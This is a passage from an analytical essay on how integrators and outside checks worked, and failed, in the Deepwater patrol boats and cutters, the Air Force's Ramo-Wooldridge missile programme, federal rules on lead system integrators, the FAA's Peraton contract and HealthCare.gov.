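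The Navy, which had lengthened its own, larger patrol boats, could also have checked the work. Congressman Christopher Carney said the Navy's combat craft department had predicted trouble in 2002 and offered a detailed analysis for about $60,000. Rear Admiral Gary Blore, who ran Deepwater for the Coast Guard, replied that the money would only have paid for a week or two of reading documents, not for a full computer analysis. Even a week or two of reading might have led a competent reader to ask why the first calculation used thicker plating than the boats had. Carney also noted that the Navy had lengthened a single boat as a trial before converting others. Anton conceded that, in hindsight, Deepwater could have done the same. All eight boats had entered the yard by the time the first hull buckled.

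### Buckling at sea

In September 2004, six months after delivery, the *Matagorda* made a high-speed run to escape Hurricane Ivan. When it arrived, the crew found that the side of the hull and the main deck had buckled near the middle of the boat. The damage was in the old structure, well away from the section Bollinger had added at the stern.

Within weeks the Coast Guard refused to accept more boats until ICGS had fixed the design. ICGS added three reinforcing bands along the hull, and the Coast Guard took delivery of the remaining four. In 2005 another boat, the *Nunivak*, deformed behind the new bands, where computer models had predicted no high stress. That July the Coast Guard told Congress that it was ending the conversions at eight because the old hulls were in much worse condition than expected and the lengthened boats might not meet its needs after the attacks of September 2001.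 Deformation continued, in some cases until the hull was breached. On 30 November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats.

Northrop maintained that nobody had found the root cause. Investigators found that a stiffening strip under the *Matagorda*'s deck, directly beneath the place that buckled, had been left unwelded when the original boat was built. An outside engineering firm judged the overall design adequate for every expected condition and could not reproduce the *Nunivak*'s damage in its model. Anton added that the *Matagorda* had been operating near or beyond its design limits. The specification provided for unrestricted use only in seas averaging up to about four feet, and only for survival in seas of eight to thirteen feet. Congressman Mark Souder objected that the Coast Guard goes out precisely when conditions are bad.

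The bad weld and the worn metal were faults in individual parts, so the low section modulus may not explain all the damage. But this does not clear the people who approved the design. The old boats' condition was one of the concerns the Coast Guard had raised in 2000, and an assessment of the joined hull needed to take account of it. A model that cannot reproduce an observed failure is also weak evidence that the structure was adequate.

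### Dishonest or careless

The Justice Department sued Bollinger in July 2011 under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government or causes someone else to do so. The Act can therefore apply to a subcontractor that never bills the government itself. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth.

Vance dismissed the case in 2013. She reasoned that three runs full of wrong inputs suggested the engineer did not know the right ones, and she found no sign that anyone at the yard knew the true figure in 2002. She thought the most natural reading of the chief executive's email was as a wish to take part in any review. She also held the Coast Guard's conduct against the government. The Coast Guard had seen the reported strength fall by almost 2,000 cubic inches, accepted boats without the promised review, and kept paying for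 more than two years after the first hull buckled.

The appeals court reversed her decision in December 2014. Davis held that the government did not have to show that Bollinger knew the correct number. The yard had declined an outside review while worrying about what it might find, and had then submitted the highest of three inconsistent results. Davis held that this was enough to infer recklessness. He thought the argument about the Coast Guard's own knowledge should wait for a later stage.

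In another email, from October 2004, the same Bollinger vice president wrote that "we did lead the [Coast Guard] into a false sense of security". The government conceded that this did not prove what he had known two years earlier. Which judge read the evidence better matters less for the design of checks than for Bollinger's reputation, because an outside engineer who repeated the calculation with the real plate thickness would have caught either a lie or a mistake.

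### Certificates for the electronics

Lockheed's work on the same boats is an example of self-certification. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) examined two sets of requirements that the contractor had certified as met.

The contract required all cable added to the boats to be low-smoke, because ordinary insulation gives off dense, toxic smoke when it burns. About 85 cables on each boat, or 680 across the eight, did not comply. The contractor asked for an exemption in May 2004, two months after delivering the *Matagorda*, and the Coast Guard granted it in December, after it had accepted several boats. Neither side had established how flammable or toxic the substitute cables were.

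The other set of requirements concerned weather. Thirty components mounted on the outside of each patrol boat, and twelve more on the small boat it launched, either failed the contract's environmental requirements or had never been tested against them. On the *Matagorda*'s certification form, the contractor wrote that no weather requirement applied and that certification was "not really beneficial", although the same form cited the military standard that contained the weather limits. The inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed the problem if it had reviewed the paperwork. The Coast Guard said it was unaware of the problem until July 2005, after it had accepted seven of the eight boats.

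In August 2006 the contractor proposed to seek waivers instead of running tests. It argued, among other things, that the boats would probably never meet such weather in their assigned duties. By then all eight were based at Key West, Florida. But when the contractor bought the equipment, the Coast Guard had planned to station them on the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts. It moved them to Key West because of the hull problems, which were in Northrop's half of the project. The contractor was in effect using those problems to excuse a failure in Lockheed's half.

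Moosally defended the choices. He said the 85 cables were among about 490 on each boat, and that many were short leads, such as those between a computer and a printer, or ran outside on the mast. Replacing the cables supplied with commercial equipment could have voided its warranties. Lockheed had raised the matter with the Coast Guard in December 2003, before any delivery, and received verbal approval. He also said that Lockheed's own engineers had discovered the weather problem in July 2005, while preparing for a larger ship, and had told the Coast Guard at once. He said the electronics worked well and the crews thought highly of them. That may be true, and the cables and antennas did not cause the boats' withdrawal. But a customer can weigh a departure from its requirements only if it knows about it, and a certificate of compliance indicates that there are no departures.

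A Northrop executive named Teel told Congress that ICGS "does not self-certify" and cited 46 independent certifications, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. Those certifications were for a different ship, the National Security Cutter. Anton mentioned the same 46 at the House hearing, along with some 978 standards in that ship's contract. Where no third party was involved, he said, the contractor had to assemble evidence of compliance and submit it to the Coast Guard. One certification may cover many standards, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of standards that were independently certified. But his account does show that outsiders certified some of the work and the contractor vouched for the rest. The inspector general had the incorrect self-certifications for the patrol boats' electronics.

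### The complaint to the hotline

The inspector general learned of the electronics problems from a hotline complaint in February 2006. The complainant described two and a half years of trying to make the contractor comply with the contract. If those efforts continued until the complaint, they began around August 2003, about seven months before the first delivery, and someone close to the work had recognised the faults while they were still cheap to correct. Michael DeKort, whom a U.S. House witness list for April 2007 describes as a former Lockheed project management specialist for the boats' systems, made similar criticisms in public.

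The inspector general upheld two of the complainant's four allegations, those about smoke and weather. The third was that the shielding on certain cables could let an eavesdropper pick up classified signals. The cables were of a less durable type than government guidance recommended, but the contract asked only for "shielded" cable, and tests on two boats found no leaks from them. The fourth was that the security cameras left gaps in their view, which was true, but the contract did not specify how many cameras to install or what they should cover. A certificate of compliance could therefore have been accurate on both points despite the cameras' blind spots. Even an outsider checking work against a contract cannot make up for a requirement that was never written into it.

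### The National Security Cutter

The National Security Cutter, Deepwater's most important ship, shows a different weakness, because the customer's engineers found its fault early. The ship was to operate 230 days a year for 30 years. In December 2002 Coast Guard engineers warned the programme's managers that the structure would suffer from metal fatigue before the 30 years were up. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the National Security Cutter* (2007) traces their warnings through emails, memoranda and briefings up to January 2005. Two outside reviewers agreed, and the head of the Coast Guard's engineering directorate recommended delaying production until the flaws were resolved.

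The Coast Guard authorised construction in June 2004 anyway. Its managers later said that they had balanced cost, schedule and performance, and that delay would have raised the price. Skinner could find no documented basis for the decision. A third independent assessment, by Navy experts, confirmed the engineers' concerns and identified further deficiencies. ICGS held technical authority over the design, but the Coast Guard still decided whether to build, so it cannot blame the contract alone for ignoring its own staff.

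Northrop disputed the forecast. Anton said that engineers can build a fatigue model from first principles or adjust it to match ships with a known history. The first method predicted that the cutter would crack early, but it had also predicted cracks after eight years in a class of destroyers that lasted thirty years without any. The adjusted model predicted a fatigue life of more than thirty years for the cutter. Blore said that the cutter's problem was long-term wear, whereas the patrol boats' had been basic strength, and that the two sides had agreed on a reinforcement. The disagreement was a real technical one, and settling it before construction would have been simpler than modifying ships already being built.

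Skinner also had trouble finding out what the contractors knew. He testified that during the cutter audit they demanded his questions in advance and insisted that a manager or lawyer sit in on interviews, conditions he had never encountered in 39 years. Moosally said it was standard practice to ask what an interview would cover and to have a lawyer there to protect employees. He recalled only one request for interviews. Although the inspector general had legal powers and could see the Coast Guard's files, he could not question the people who had designed the ship, and he conducted no formal interviews with staff of ICGS or its parent companies.

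### Who paid

The Coast Guard bore the initial losses, and it kept paying ICGS for Bollinger's work until at least late December 2006, weeks after withdrawing the boats. To cover the missing patrols, it assigned extra crews to eight of its unconverted boats, which wore those boats out faster, and extended the loan of larger craft from the Navy. On 17 May 2007, a month after announcing that it would take over the integrator's role, the Coast Guard revoked its acceptance of all eight lengthened boats.

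The Justice Department had begun its investigation by then. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), it had reportedly told Lockheed, Northrop and other firms in December 2006 to preserve their documents. But the department's lawsuit over the hulls named only Bollinger companies, at the bottom of the contracting chain, and not the integrator that had proposed the conversion or the Northrop division that had subcontracted it.

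Trade publications reported different sums at stake. Professional Mariner's *Feds renew lawsuit against Bollinger in cutter cracked-hull case* cited at least $78 million paid for hull work, while WorkBoat reported $38.6 million in damages, which the court could triple. Bollinger settled in December 2015, eleven years after the *Matagorda* buckled. According to the Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*, the company paid $8.5 million and gave up its own contract claims, without any finding of liability. The payment was 11 percent of the $78 million and 22 percent of the $38.6 million.

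ICGS had meanwhile earned bonuses. A congressman who had led hearings on the programme said in the debate on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Integrated Deepwater Program Reform Act* (2007) that the Coast Guard had rated the integrator between "very good" and "excellent" during its first four years. The award fees for that period came to about $16 million for all of Deepwater, nearly twice what Bollinger later paid.

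## Keeping the integrator separate from the builders

Boeing wrote some of the software it had to evaluate on Future Combat Systems, and the two companies that owned the Deepwater integrator supplied Deepwater's ships and electronics. Half a century earlier, the US Air Force had instead hired a new firm, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, to direct the engineering of its first intercontinental ballistic missiles and barred it from making the hardware.

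### Why the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge

In February 1954 a committee of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that its Atlas missile project needed radical reorganisation. Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, had worked on Atlas since 1946, for a time with its own money. Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, who took over the programme that August, could either make Convair the prime contractor or place a separate firm above Convair and the other manufacturers. Schriever thought Convair was keeping the guidance and electronics work for itself despite having little experience of either, according to Johnson's official history, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002). The government could not hire its own scientists to direct the work because civil service pay was too low.

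Schriever's office recommended Ramo-Wooldridge in a message that the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960) later reprinted. The office said the firm would be technically objective because it was new and had no "production and sales motive", and that it would remain ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any component. The aircraft industry was by then campaigning against the firm, and in February 1955 the Air Force put the hardware ban in a formal memo, partly to keep some of the industry's support.

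### What Ramo-Wooldridge could see and order

A 1956 agreement required Ramo-Wooldridge to solve interface problems between subsystems, oversee the design of each subsystem and of the whole weapon, and set the schedule and monitor progress against it. Preventing cross-component failures was therefore an explicit part of its contract.

Each month Ramo-Wooldridge's staff chaired a formal meeting with the contractors. They then issued technical directives specifying what a contractor was to change, and drafted any matching changes to its contract. Air Force officers reviewed the directives, and a separate Air Force buying office amended the contracts. Ramo-Wooldridge could direct the engineering but could not alter a contract by itself. Bringing the directives and the contracts into line took more than a year, and the Air Force did not introduce procedures for estimating the cost of directives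 until February 1957.

The firm also checked contractors' designs by redoing the analysis. Convair's nose cone would have become so hot on re-entry that nobody could test it in a laboratory. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers, working with outside scientists, found that a blunt nose would stay cool enough to test and would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter nose needs a smaller rocket, so the missile's weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. A firm that sold engines would have had less reason to look for those reductions. The engineers also recalculated the Martin Company's planned flight path for a second missile, Titan, and added 600 miles to its range.

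The engineers also considered the whole missile when they planned its tests. They wanted nine out of ten test flights to succeed, so each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time. If four subsystems each fail 2.5 percent of the time, about 90 percent of flights succeed (0.975⁴), but only if nothing goes wrong between the subsystems. The Air Force could not afford enough flights to prove such low failure rates, so the engineers planned thorough ground tests of every component and reserved the flights for studying how subsystems affected one another. The first flights would carry only the airframe, engines and autopilot. Later flights would add more subsystems until the complete missile flew with its warhead, so that if a flight failed just after an addition, the engineers would know where to look first.

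Much of the evidence for the firm's success comes from people with a stake in it. Johnson notes that Schriever and Ramo-Wooldridge both needed proof of the firm's value, and they documented the contractors' mistakes that it caught. In 1960 a committee concluded that the arrangement had worked "extremely well", but several of its members had helped choose the firm. The change to Atlas is firmer evidence because the Air Force adopted the three-engine design in December 1954, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

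### Why rivals and Congress still objected

Aircraft manufacturers wanted the Air Force to hire one of them to deliver each complete weapon, as Air Force regulations normally provided. They saw Ramo-Wooldridge as a future competitor with inside knowledge of the Air Force's plans and the manufacturers' abilities. The hardware ban covered ballistic missiles, but the firm could use that knowledge to win other work.

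The choice of suppliers was especially sensitive. Schriever had Ramo-Wooldridge award contracts to potential suppliers, partly to assess them. He then had the firm contribute to the boards that picked the winners. Johnson calls this a serious and possibly illegal departure from the rule that only officials control selection. In the milder account in Air Force/Space Digest (1964), the firm's staff offered technical advice but had no say in the final decision. Both accounts may be accurate, but advice from people who had already studied the bidders probably carried weight.

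Some contractors responded by withholding information. In 1955, Convair and others refused to put Ramo-Wooldridge on the distribution list for documents it was supposed to receive. Because of its privileged position, the firm saw less of the work it had to coordinate.

The integrator itself also weakened the separation. Its founders, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, believed their company could not grow without manufacturing, so it moved into computers, semiconductors and aircraft components. They kept the missile work separate in a unit called Space Technology Laboratories (STL). But after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Air Force let the company build hardware for testing nose cones, and STL went on to build space probes. A year later the company merged with Thompson Products, a components manufacturer, to form TRW. STL became a subsidiary with a separate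 board that had no TRW directors or senior managers, but TRW still earned a significant profit from it.

Representative Chet Holifield held hearings in early 1959. Critics there attacked STL's "intimate and privileged position". TRW could have sold STL to public investors, but the Secretary of the Air Force vetoed the plan because the new owners would also use STL to make a profit. Holifield's committee agreed and recommended turning STL into a non-profit corporation.

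STL had grown far beyond its original purpose. The Air Force's own study committee, under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, had the broader concern that STL's continued operation could "restrict the free flow and competition of technical ideas". It recommended a civilian adviser that would evaluate new ideas, sketch initial designs, assess contractors' proposals and monitor progress. The adviser was not to compete with industry, even for experimental systems.

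### The Aerospace Corporation

The Air Force created the non-profit Aerospace Corporation in June 1960. At Schriever's insistence, STL continued to direct the engineering of the ballistic missiles, while the new corporation took over the rest, including the growing space programmes. Its powers were narrower than Ramo-Wooldridge's. In its first annual report, the Aerospace Corporation described its job as planning future systems, doing the initial engineering, and reviewing and steering the contractors' work. Private industry would handle detailed technical direction unless the Secretary of the Air Force decided otherwise in a particular case.

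A non-profit adviser had no shareholders, but it still had some reasons to expand. Background notes to the Millikan report, which did not represent a unanimous view, warned that only the Air Force could limit a non-profit corporation's size, whereas a negotiated fee might restrain a commercial firm. The committee also expected monitoring would "inevitably" draw the adviser into the details of each programme, and told the Air Force to guard against excessive direction of contractors.

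### What separation leaves open

A coordinator that sells no parts gains nothing by approving a bad one. Ramo-Wooldridge could remove two engines from Atlas without losing a sale. The Deepwater integrator would have had less to lose by insisting on an outside strength calculation if its owners had not shared in the hull work.

Separation helps much less when the fault lies in the coordinator's own plan. The Air Force was to base its requests for proposals on the Aerospace Corporation's initial engineering, and Aerospace staff would then review the winning contractors' work. If the initial specification left out an interface, the reviewers might miss the gap too, because they would be checking the work against a document their own colleagues had written.

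The missile programme had a flaw of this kind in its schedule. To save time, Schriever ordered the missiles, production tools, launch bases and training to be developed at once, a method he called concurrency. A late change to one component could therefore force contractors to discard tools and rebuild bases. In the foreword to Johnson's history, Richard Hallion, the Air Force Historian, writes that bypassing red tape also removed some necessary checks, which led to a series of failed test flights and cost overruns. Ramo-Wooldridge helped to set and monitor the schedule, and the hardware ban gave the company no new reason to question concurrency.

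Engineers on SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air defence network, rejected another assumption behind Schriever's method, that experts could settle a system's requirements at the start. In their experience, operators and programmers worked out what the system should do as they got to know it, so the command that would use it had to take part from the beginning. Early users can expose errors in the plan that checking the parts against their specifications would miss.

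Like the Aerospace Corporation, an AI orchestrator that writes no code has no component of its own to defend. But if it overlooked time zones when it briefed the subagents building the clinic's booking service, it may well overlook them again when it reviews their work.

### The case against separation

An integrator that builds nothing may lose touch with how things work in practice. Robert Everett, who led the division of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that had shaped much of SAGE, argued in the 1950s that systems work "becomes stagnant" without close support from research and development. He had an interest in that conclusion, because he was arguing for his own division to integrate SAGE. The System Development Corporation, an offshoot of the RAND research institute with experience in programming and training, was also a candidate. Experts from Lincoln, its rival for the job, were unimpressed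 by its presentation because it seemed to regard systems engineering as little more than operations analysis and computer programming, and the Air Force's experts agreed.

An integrator that is barred from production can still do some practical work. Ramo-Wooldridge spent about 10 percent of its 1957 missile budget on its own experiments, and the Aerospace Corporation's duties included research and experimentation. But experiments don't give an integrator all the knowledge it would gain from manufacturing. By 1960 the Millikan committee thought several manufacturers could manage weapons as complex as the missiles. It wanted detailed technical direction to pass eventually to competing firms, either manufacturers or specialist engineering companies that did no manufacturing.

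The integrator's motive to make the design easy to build is harder to preserve. A firm that will earn its money in production has that motive, while an adviser may have collected its fee before production problems appear. An integrator without a production role may also try to get one, as Ramo-Wooldridge did. The Army had hoped to avoid this problem by keeping Boeing focused on development, but in 2008 it extended Boeing's role to early production of Future Combat Systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, a GAO official told Congress that by doing so the Army had "effectively ceded a key point of leverage", its control over who would build the equipment.

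These are good reasons to let an integrator run experiments and employ people who have built things, but weaker reasons to let it sell the parts it approves, because the customer then loses the objectivity it was paying for.

### Federal rules since 2005

Concern about Future Combat Systems and Deepwater led Congress to write its own rules for keeping integrators separate from builders. The table summarises them from the U.S. Code and the Congressional Research Service's account.

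| Law | What it forbids | Exceptions | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal year 2006, drafted in 2005 | Nothing; it defines the two types of LSI and orders a study | None needed | The Coast Guard ban still relies on its definitions |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2007, enacted October 2006 | An LSI on a major defence system may not have a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it | The Secretary of Defense certifies that the department chose the firm for that part by competition and guarded against conflicts of interest, or a subcontractor chose the firm through a process it did not control | Title 10, section 4292 |
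| Defence act for fiscal year 2008, enacted January 2008 | Since October 2010, new LSI contracts on a major defence system for any firm that was not already integrating that system in January 2008; also new LSI contracts once a system is past low-rate initial production | For systems past that stage, a written finding that continuing without an LSI is impracticable, with a plan to phase the role out | Note to section 4292 |
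| Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, May 2009 | Nothing directly; it ordered tighter and more uniform conflict-of-interest rules for major defence programmes within 270 days | Left to the regulations | Summarised in a note in Title 10 |
| Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 | Private firms as LSIs for the Coast Guard; financial stakes by an LSI or first-tier subcontractor in lower-tier subcontractors | Stakes are allowed after open competition by the prime contractor, or by the integrator or a subcontractor; after a choice the interested firm did not control; or if the Commandant finds that the award followed procurement law | Title 14, section 1105 |

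The 2006 limit resembles the Air Force's hardware ban but is looser, because an integrator may still build a part if it wins the work in a fair competition. The law also lets the integrator do any work needed to join the systems together. That would arguably include shared software such as SOSCOE, which Boeing wrote for Future Combat Systems. The limit applied only to contracts signed after 31 December 2006, so it did not cover the one Boeing had signed earlier that year.

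The 2008 restriction goes much further by barring any firm from becoming the LSI for an entirely new major defence system. The department may still hire contractors for support work if federal employees decide the course of action and judge the best technical performance. Such a contractor must not perform inherently governmental functions or recommend an award to a firm that it wholly or partly owns. These conditions leave room for an adviser like the Aerospace Corporation. While the other rules are mostly about who profits, these come closest to dealing with a faulty plan because they give the final technical judgement to someone other than the contractor.

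A later section of Title 14 of the U.S. Code, *Extension of major acquisition program contracts*, lets the Coast Guard buy more units under an existing contract without competition in some cases, but it does not lift the ban on private integrators.

The defence restrictions survived a period of deregulation. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), the defence act for fiscal year 2026 included measures to remove statutory barriers to buying commercial products, but Section 4292 and its note were still in the U.S. Code in mid-2026. A matching clause, DFARS's *Limitations on Contractors Acting as Lead System Integrators* (2022), was still in the defence procurement regulation in early February 2026. The department was then rewriting that part of the regulation, but a new regulation cannot repeal the statute.

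### Integrators in 2025 and 2026

Golden Dome, the planned missile defence shield for the United States, is a Defense Department programme, so the 2008 restriction applies to it. Boeing was the LSI for an earlier national missile defence programme, but that would help Boeing only if Golden Dome counted as the same major system. If Golden Dome is a new system, the department may buy support from contractors but may not make any of them the LSI. Whether a Golden Dome contract breaks the restriction depends on the tasks it assigns, whatever the contractor's title.

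Civilian agencies have more freedom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) belongs to the Department of Transportation, so neither the defence restrictions nor the Coast Guard ban covers it. On 4 December 2025 it chose Peraton, a defence contractor, as "prime integrator" for a new national air traffic control system (Holland & Knight, 2026). Peraton oversees the subcontractors that upgrade the telecommunications and radar equipment (Bloomberg Government, *Peraton Wins Contract to Oversee US Air Traffic Overhaul*, 2025). Its early tasks include replacing copper lines with fibre and installing voice switches. The department wants the new system in place by the end of 2028.

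The contract ties Peraton's profit to delivery benchmarks, according to Particle's *Peraton Chosen to Lead FAA's Brand New Air Traffic Control Overhaul*. That is stricter than the Future Combat Systems contract, which paid much of its fee for effort. But a delivery benchmark can reward a firm for installing radios and radars on time even if they work badly together, unless it includes a test of the combined system. It is unclear whether the contract also bars Peraton from supplying equipment or provides for an outside review of its plan. The hardware bar in section 4292 does not cover this contract, because it applies only to the Defense Department.

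The arrangement ran into trouble within months. In August, Pawlyk (2026) reported in *Politico* that FAA officials were unhappy with Peraton's performance under its $1.5 billion contract and might reduce its role. The concerns included its oversight of subcontractors and delays at a site in Alaska, according to AVweb's *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (2026). One unnamed source said Peraton had "basically not done any work", but also that the FAA had hindered its efforts to work directly with agency staff. Another said the FAA had kept significant control over individual projects. The FAA and Peraton denied the reports and said the programme was making progress. If the sources are right, the FAA hired an integrator without giving it the access that Ramo-Wooldridge had needed to do the job.

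## Customers that took over integration themselves

An agency that no longer trusts outside integrators can coordinate its contractors itself. The Coast Guard decided to do this in April 2007, after withdrawing its eight lengthened patrol boats, and in 2010 Congress barred it from going back to a private integrator. The Coast Guard had engineers checking its contractors' designs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, ended up in the same role without quite deciding to when it built the insurance website HealthCare.gov. Its technical leaders believed the agency was doing the integrator's work, but CMS had never clearly assigned that work to anyone.

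### The same shipyard under different supervision

The Coast Guard split Deepwater into separate programmes in 2007, according to GAO's *Coast Guard Acquisitions* (2020). The first major purchase it took back was the Fast Response Cutter, a new patrol boat to replace the ageing 110-foot boats. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Coast Guard's Acquisition of the Sentinel Class* (2012), the Coast Guard held a competition and in September 2008 signed a fixed-price contract, worth $88.2 million for the design and the first boat, with options for up to 34 boats. The winner was Bollinger Shipyards, which the Justice Department sued in 2011 over the lengthened boats.

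So the yard was the same, and mostly the supervision changed. The Coast Guard was now separated from Bollinger's engineers by one contract instead of three. Its technical authorities, the engineers who judge whether a design is sound, reviewed the yard's drawings and calculations. The Coast Guard had also kept an office at the yard in the Deepwater years, but the new office's staff administered the contract as well.

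The Coast Guard also reduced the amount of new design by basing the boat on an existing one, the Damen 4708, and requiring the basic hull to match. The design had to follow rules set by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), and Bollinger had to test the engines on land before installing them. Some features were still new, including a stern ramp and a top speed of at least 28 knots instead of 23.8.

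At the main design review in December 2009, the technical authorities raised concerns about the boat's structure. After lengthy computer modelling, the Coast Guard concluded that even the ABS rules did not provide enough strength for its missions. By the time it changed the contract, 13 months after the review, Bollinger had finished 80 percent of the first boat and more than half of each of the next three, and had to remove completed work. The changes affected six boats, delayed each by at least 270 days and cost $6.9 million, which the Coast Guard paid because it had requested the changes.

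That was about 1 percent of the $597.3 million price of the first twelve boats. No independent party had checked the lengthened hulls as a whole. This time the customer's own engineers found the weakness before delivery. The design met the outside body's rules, so outside certification alone would have missed it.

The inspector general blamed the late discovery on a policy of putting the delivery date first. The Coast Guard approved the design review when the drawings were 80 percent complete by its own count and 71 percent by the auditors', while the Navy requires 85 percent before construction starts. The Coast Guard also ordered twelve boats before testing one in service. The later record is good. The Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Cutter Procurement* (2026) lists 77 boats ordered, compared with 58 in the original plan, and 59 in commission by August 2025. The repeat orders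 suggest that the boats do their job, though they are weaker evidence than test results.

### The Offshore Patrol Cutter

The Coast Guard used similar supervision on a much larger ship, the 360-foot Offshore Patrol Cutter. The service had its own design team and an office at the shipyard, and it required ABS certification. It planned to buy 25 ships, and in 2016 it chose Eastern Shipbuilding Group, of Panama City, Florida, to build the first ones. None had entered service by January 2026.

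Only some of the things that went wrong concern integration. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and on GAO audits, including *Coast Guard Acquisitions* (2023) and *Offshore Patrol Cutter* (2025).

| Cause | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Michael, October 2018 | Wrecked the yard as construction was about to begin; led to up to $659 million in relief and a new competition for the other 21 ships | Weather |
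| Trouble manufacturing the propulsion system | With the hurricane, delayed the first four ships by a year and a half | Production |
| Eastern's losses | Eastern said in 2025 that it could not deliver all four ships without a loss it was unable to absorb | Shipyard, which blames the programme's terms |
| Home ports and other facilities | Part of a rise in the total cost estimate from $12.5 billion to $17.6 billion between 2012 and 2022 | Budget |
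| Construction before the design was stable | Rework and further delay | Coast Guard |

The last row is largely an integration problem. A ship's pipes, cables and ventilation ducts run through many zones. If a yard builds one zone before engineers have settled those routes, a duct may later have to pass through finished steelwork, even though the workers followed their drawings for that zone. In 2023 GAO found that the Coast Guard's purchasing policy did not require the routes to be settled before work began on the first ship.

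The Coast Guard approved construction a month before the hurricane, so the storm can't explain this choice. In 2020 GAO advised the Coast Guard to stabilise the design before starting the third ship, and to show by then that the davit, the crane that lowers the ship's small boats, worked. The davit used a novel electric system that had to operate in waves of 8 to 13 feet. The Coast Guard agreed to both conditions but authorised the third ship in April 2021 without meeting either.

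Austal USA, which won the contract for the next group of ships in 2022, provides a rough comparison. GAO credits Austal and the Coast Guard with holding joint design reviews that led to timely decisions, but construction began in August 2024, again without a stable design. Austal had not been hit by a hurricane and had none of Eastern's history, so building early looks like the Coast Guard's habit. A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision either. The Coast Guard had received more than $4.5 billion for these ships by fiscal year 2025, and Congress added $4.3 billion that July. It is not yet clear whether building early will cause as much rework at Austal.

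In the same month the Department of Homeland Security cancelled Eastern's third and fourth ships. It said the first ship, due in June 2023, would arrive at the end of 2026 at the earliest (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, *DHS Cancels Contract with Eastern for OPCs 3 and 4*, 2025). GAO puts the delay at more than five years because it counts from the schedule set before the hurricane. In November Eastern also stopped work on the first two ships, citing "significant financial strain" from the programme's "structure and conditions" (USNI News, *Eastern Shipbuilding Halts Work on Coast Guard Cutter Program*, 2025).

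Lagrone (2026) reported in *Coast Guard, Eastern Shipbuilding Negotiating 'Contract Resolution'* that by May 2026 the Coast Guard and Eastern were negotiating an end to the contract. A Florida senator was blocking all Coast Guard promotions over what he described as 18 months of unanswered questions about its shipbuilding contracts. The contract ended in June. Austal began its third ship in late August, but there was still no sign of a new contract to finish Eastern's two hulls, according to Chuck Hill's CG Blog's *Austal USA Starts Construction on USCGC Ingham* (2026).

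### An integrator that nobody had appointed

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 to sell private health insurance to residents of 36 states. It had to create an account for each visitor, check their income and citizenship against other agencies' records, work out any subsidy and send the enrolment to an insurer. CMS spread the work over 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to an inspector general's summary reposted by beSpacific. CGI Federal built the core of the marketplace, Quality Software Services, Inc. (QSSI) built the account system and the hub that exchanged data with other agencies, and Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

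The fullest account is a case study by the Office of Inspector General (2017) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department. Its investigators interviewed 86 people. When they asked who had led the project, CMS staff named four different divisions between them, and several named posts that were vacant. Policy staff were in one division and technical staff in another, while a third managed the contracts. Chao (2013), CMS's deputy chief information officer, told Congress that his role had been to "guide the technical aspects" of the project, which left out policy and the overall decision to launch.

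An adviser had recommended hiring a systems integrator, but CMS's technical leaders thought the agency already filled that role. It had coordinated its own contractors before, notably for Medicare's prescription drug benefit in 2006. But staff later acknowledged that few people at CMS had experience integrating anything so large, and that their leaders had not separated integration from the agency's other duties. CGI Federal said it ended up helping to define how the systems depended on each other, which was outside its contract. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) concluded that CMS had begun the project "without effective planning or oversight practices".

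### Where the warnings stopped

The inspector general counted 18 formal, detailed warnings to CMS between July 2011 and July 2013. The table lists four sources of concern from the case study and how far each one was passed on.

| Who warned | When | Concern | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House chief information officer | Late 2011 | Leadership was fragmented; the project needed a chief executive | HHS and CMS officials |
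| CGI Federal | Weekly reports from February 2012 | Late decisions on requirements were delaying the work | CMS project staff |
| TurningPoint, a technical reviewer | Eleven reports in 2012 and 2013 | Too little planning for capacity; many coding defects | CMS technical staff only |
| McKinsey, a consulting firm | Early 2013 | The project needed a single leader | Senior CMS officials only |

The technical staff read about the poor condition of the software, while senior officials read that nobody was in charge. Chao's office never learned of McKinsey's findings. CMS acted on the advice about leadership by putting its chief operating officer in charge of the project, but it never reduced the officer's other duties or formally announced the appointment. Staff recalled that "the group sort of knew" about it.

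CGI Federal's managers later said they should have gone directly to the head of CMS instead of keeping to the normal chain of command. They wrote in their monthly report of 6 September 2013 that there was too little time for adequate performance testing, according to the House Oversight Committee's *ObamaCare Contractor Warned HHS in September of HealthCare.gov Problems* (2013). Many CMS staff also kept bad news from their superiors because they expected to succeed in the end, or because they were too busy to write reports. There had been a clear warning sign in July, when a simple tool for creating accounts in advance arrived late with 105 defects.

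### Six enrolments

An end-to-end test takes an imaginary customer through the whole system, from opening an account to choosing a plan. It is useful for oversight because it checks the connections between parts and does not rely on contractors' reports of their own work. But it cannot start until all the parts exist.

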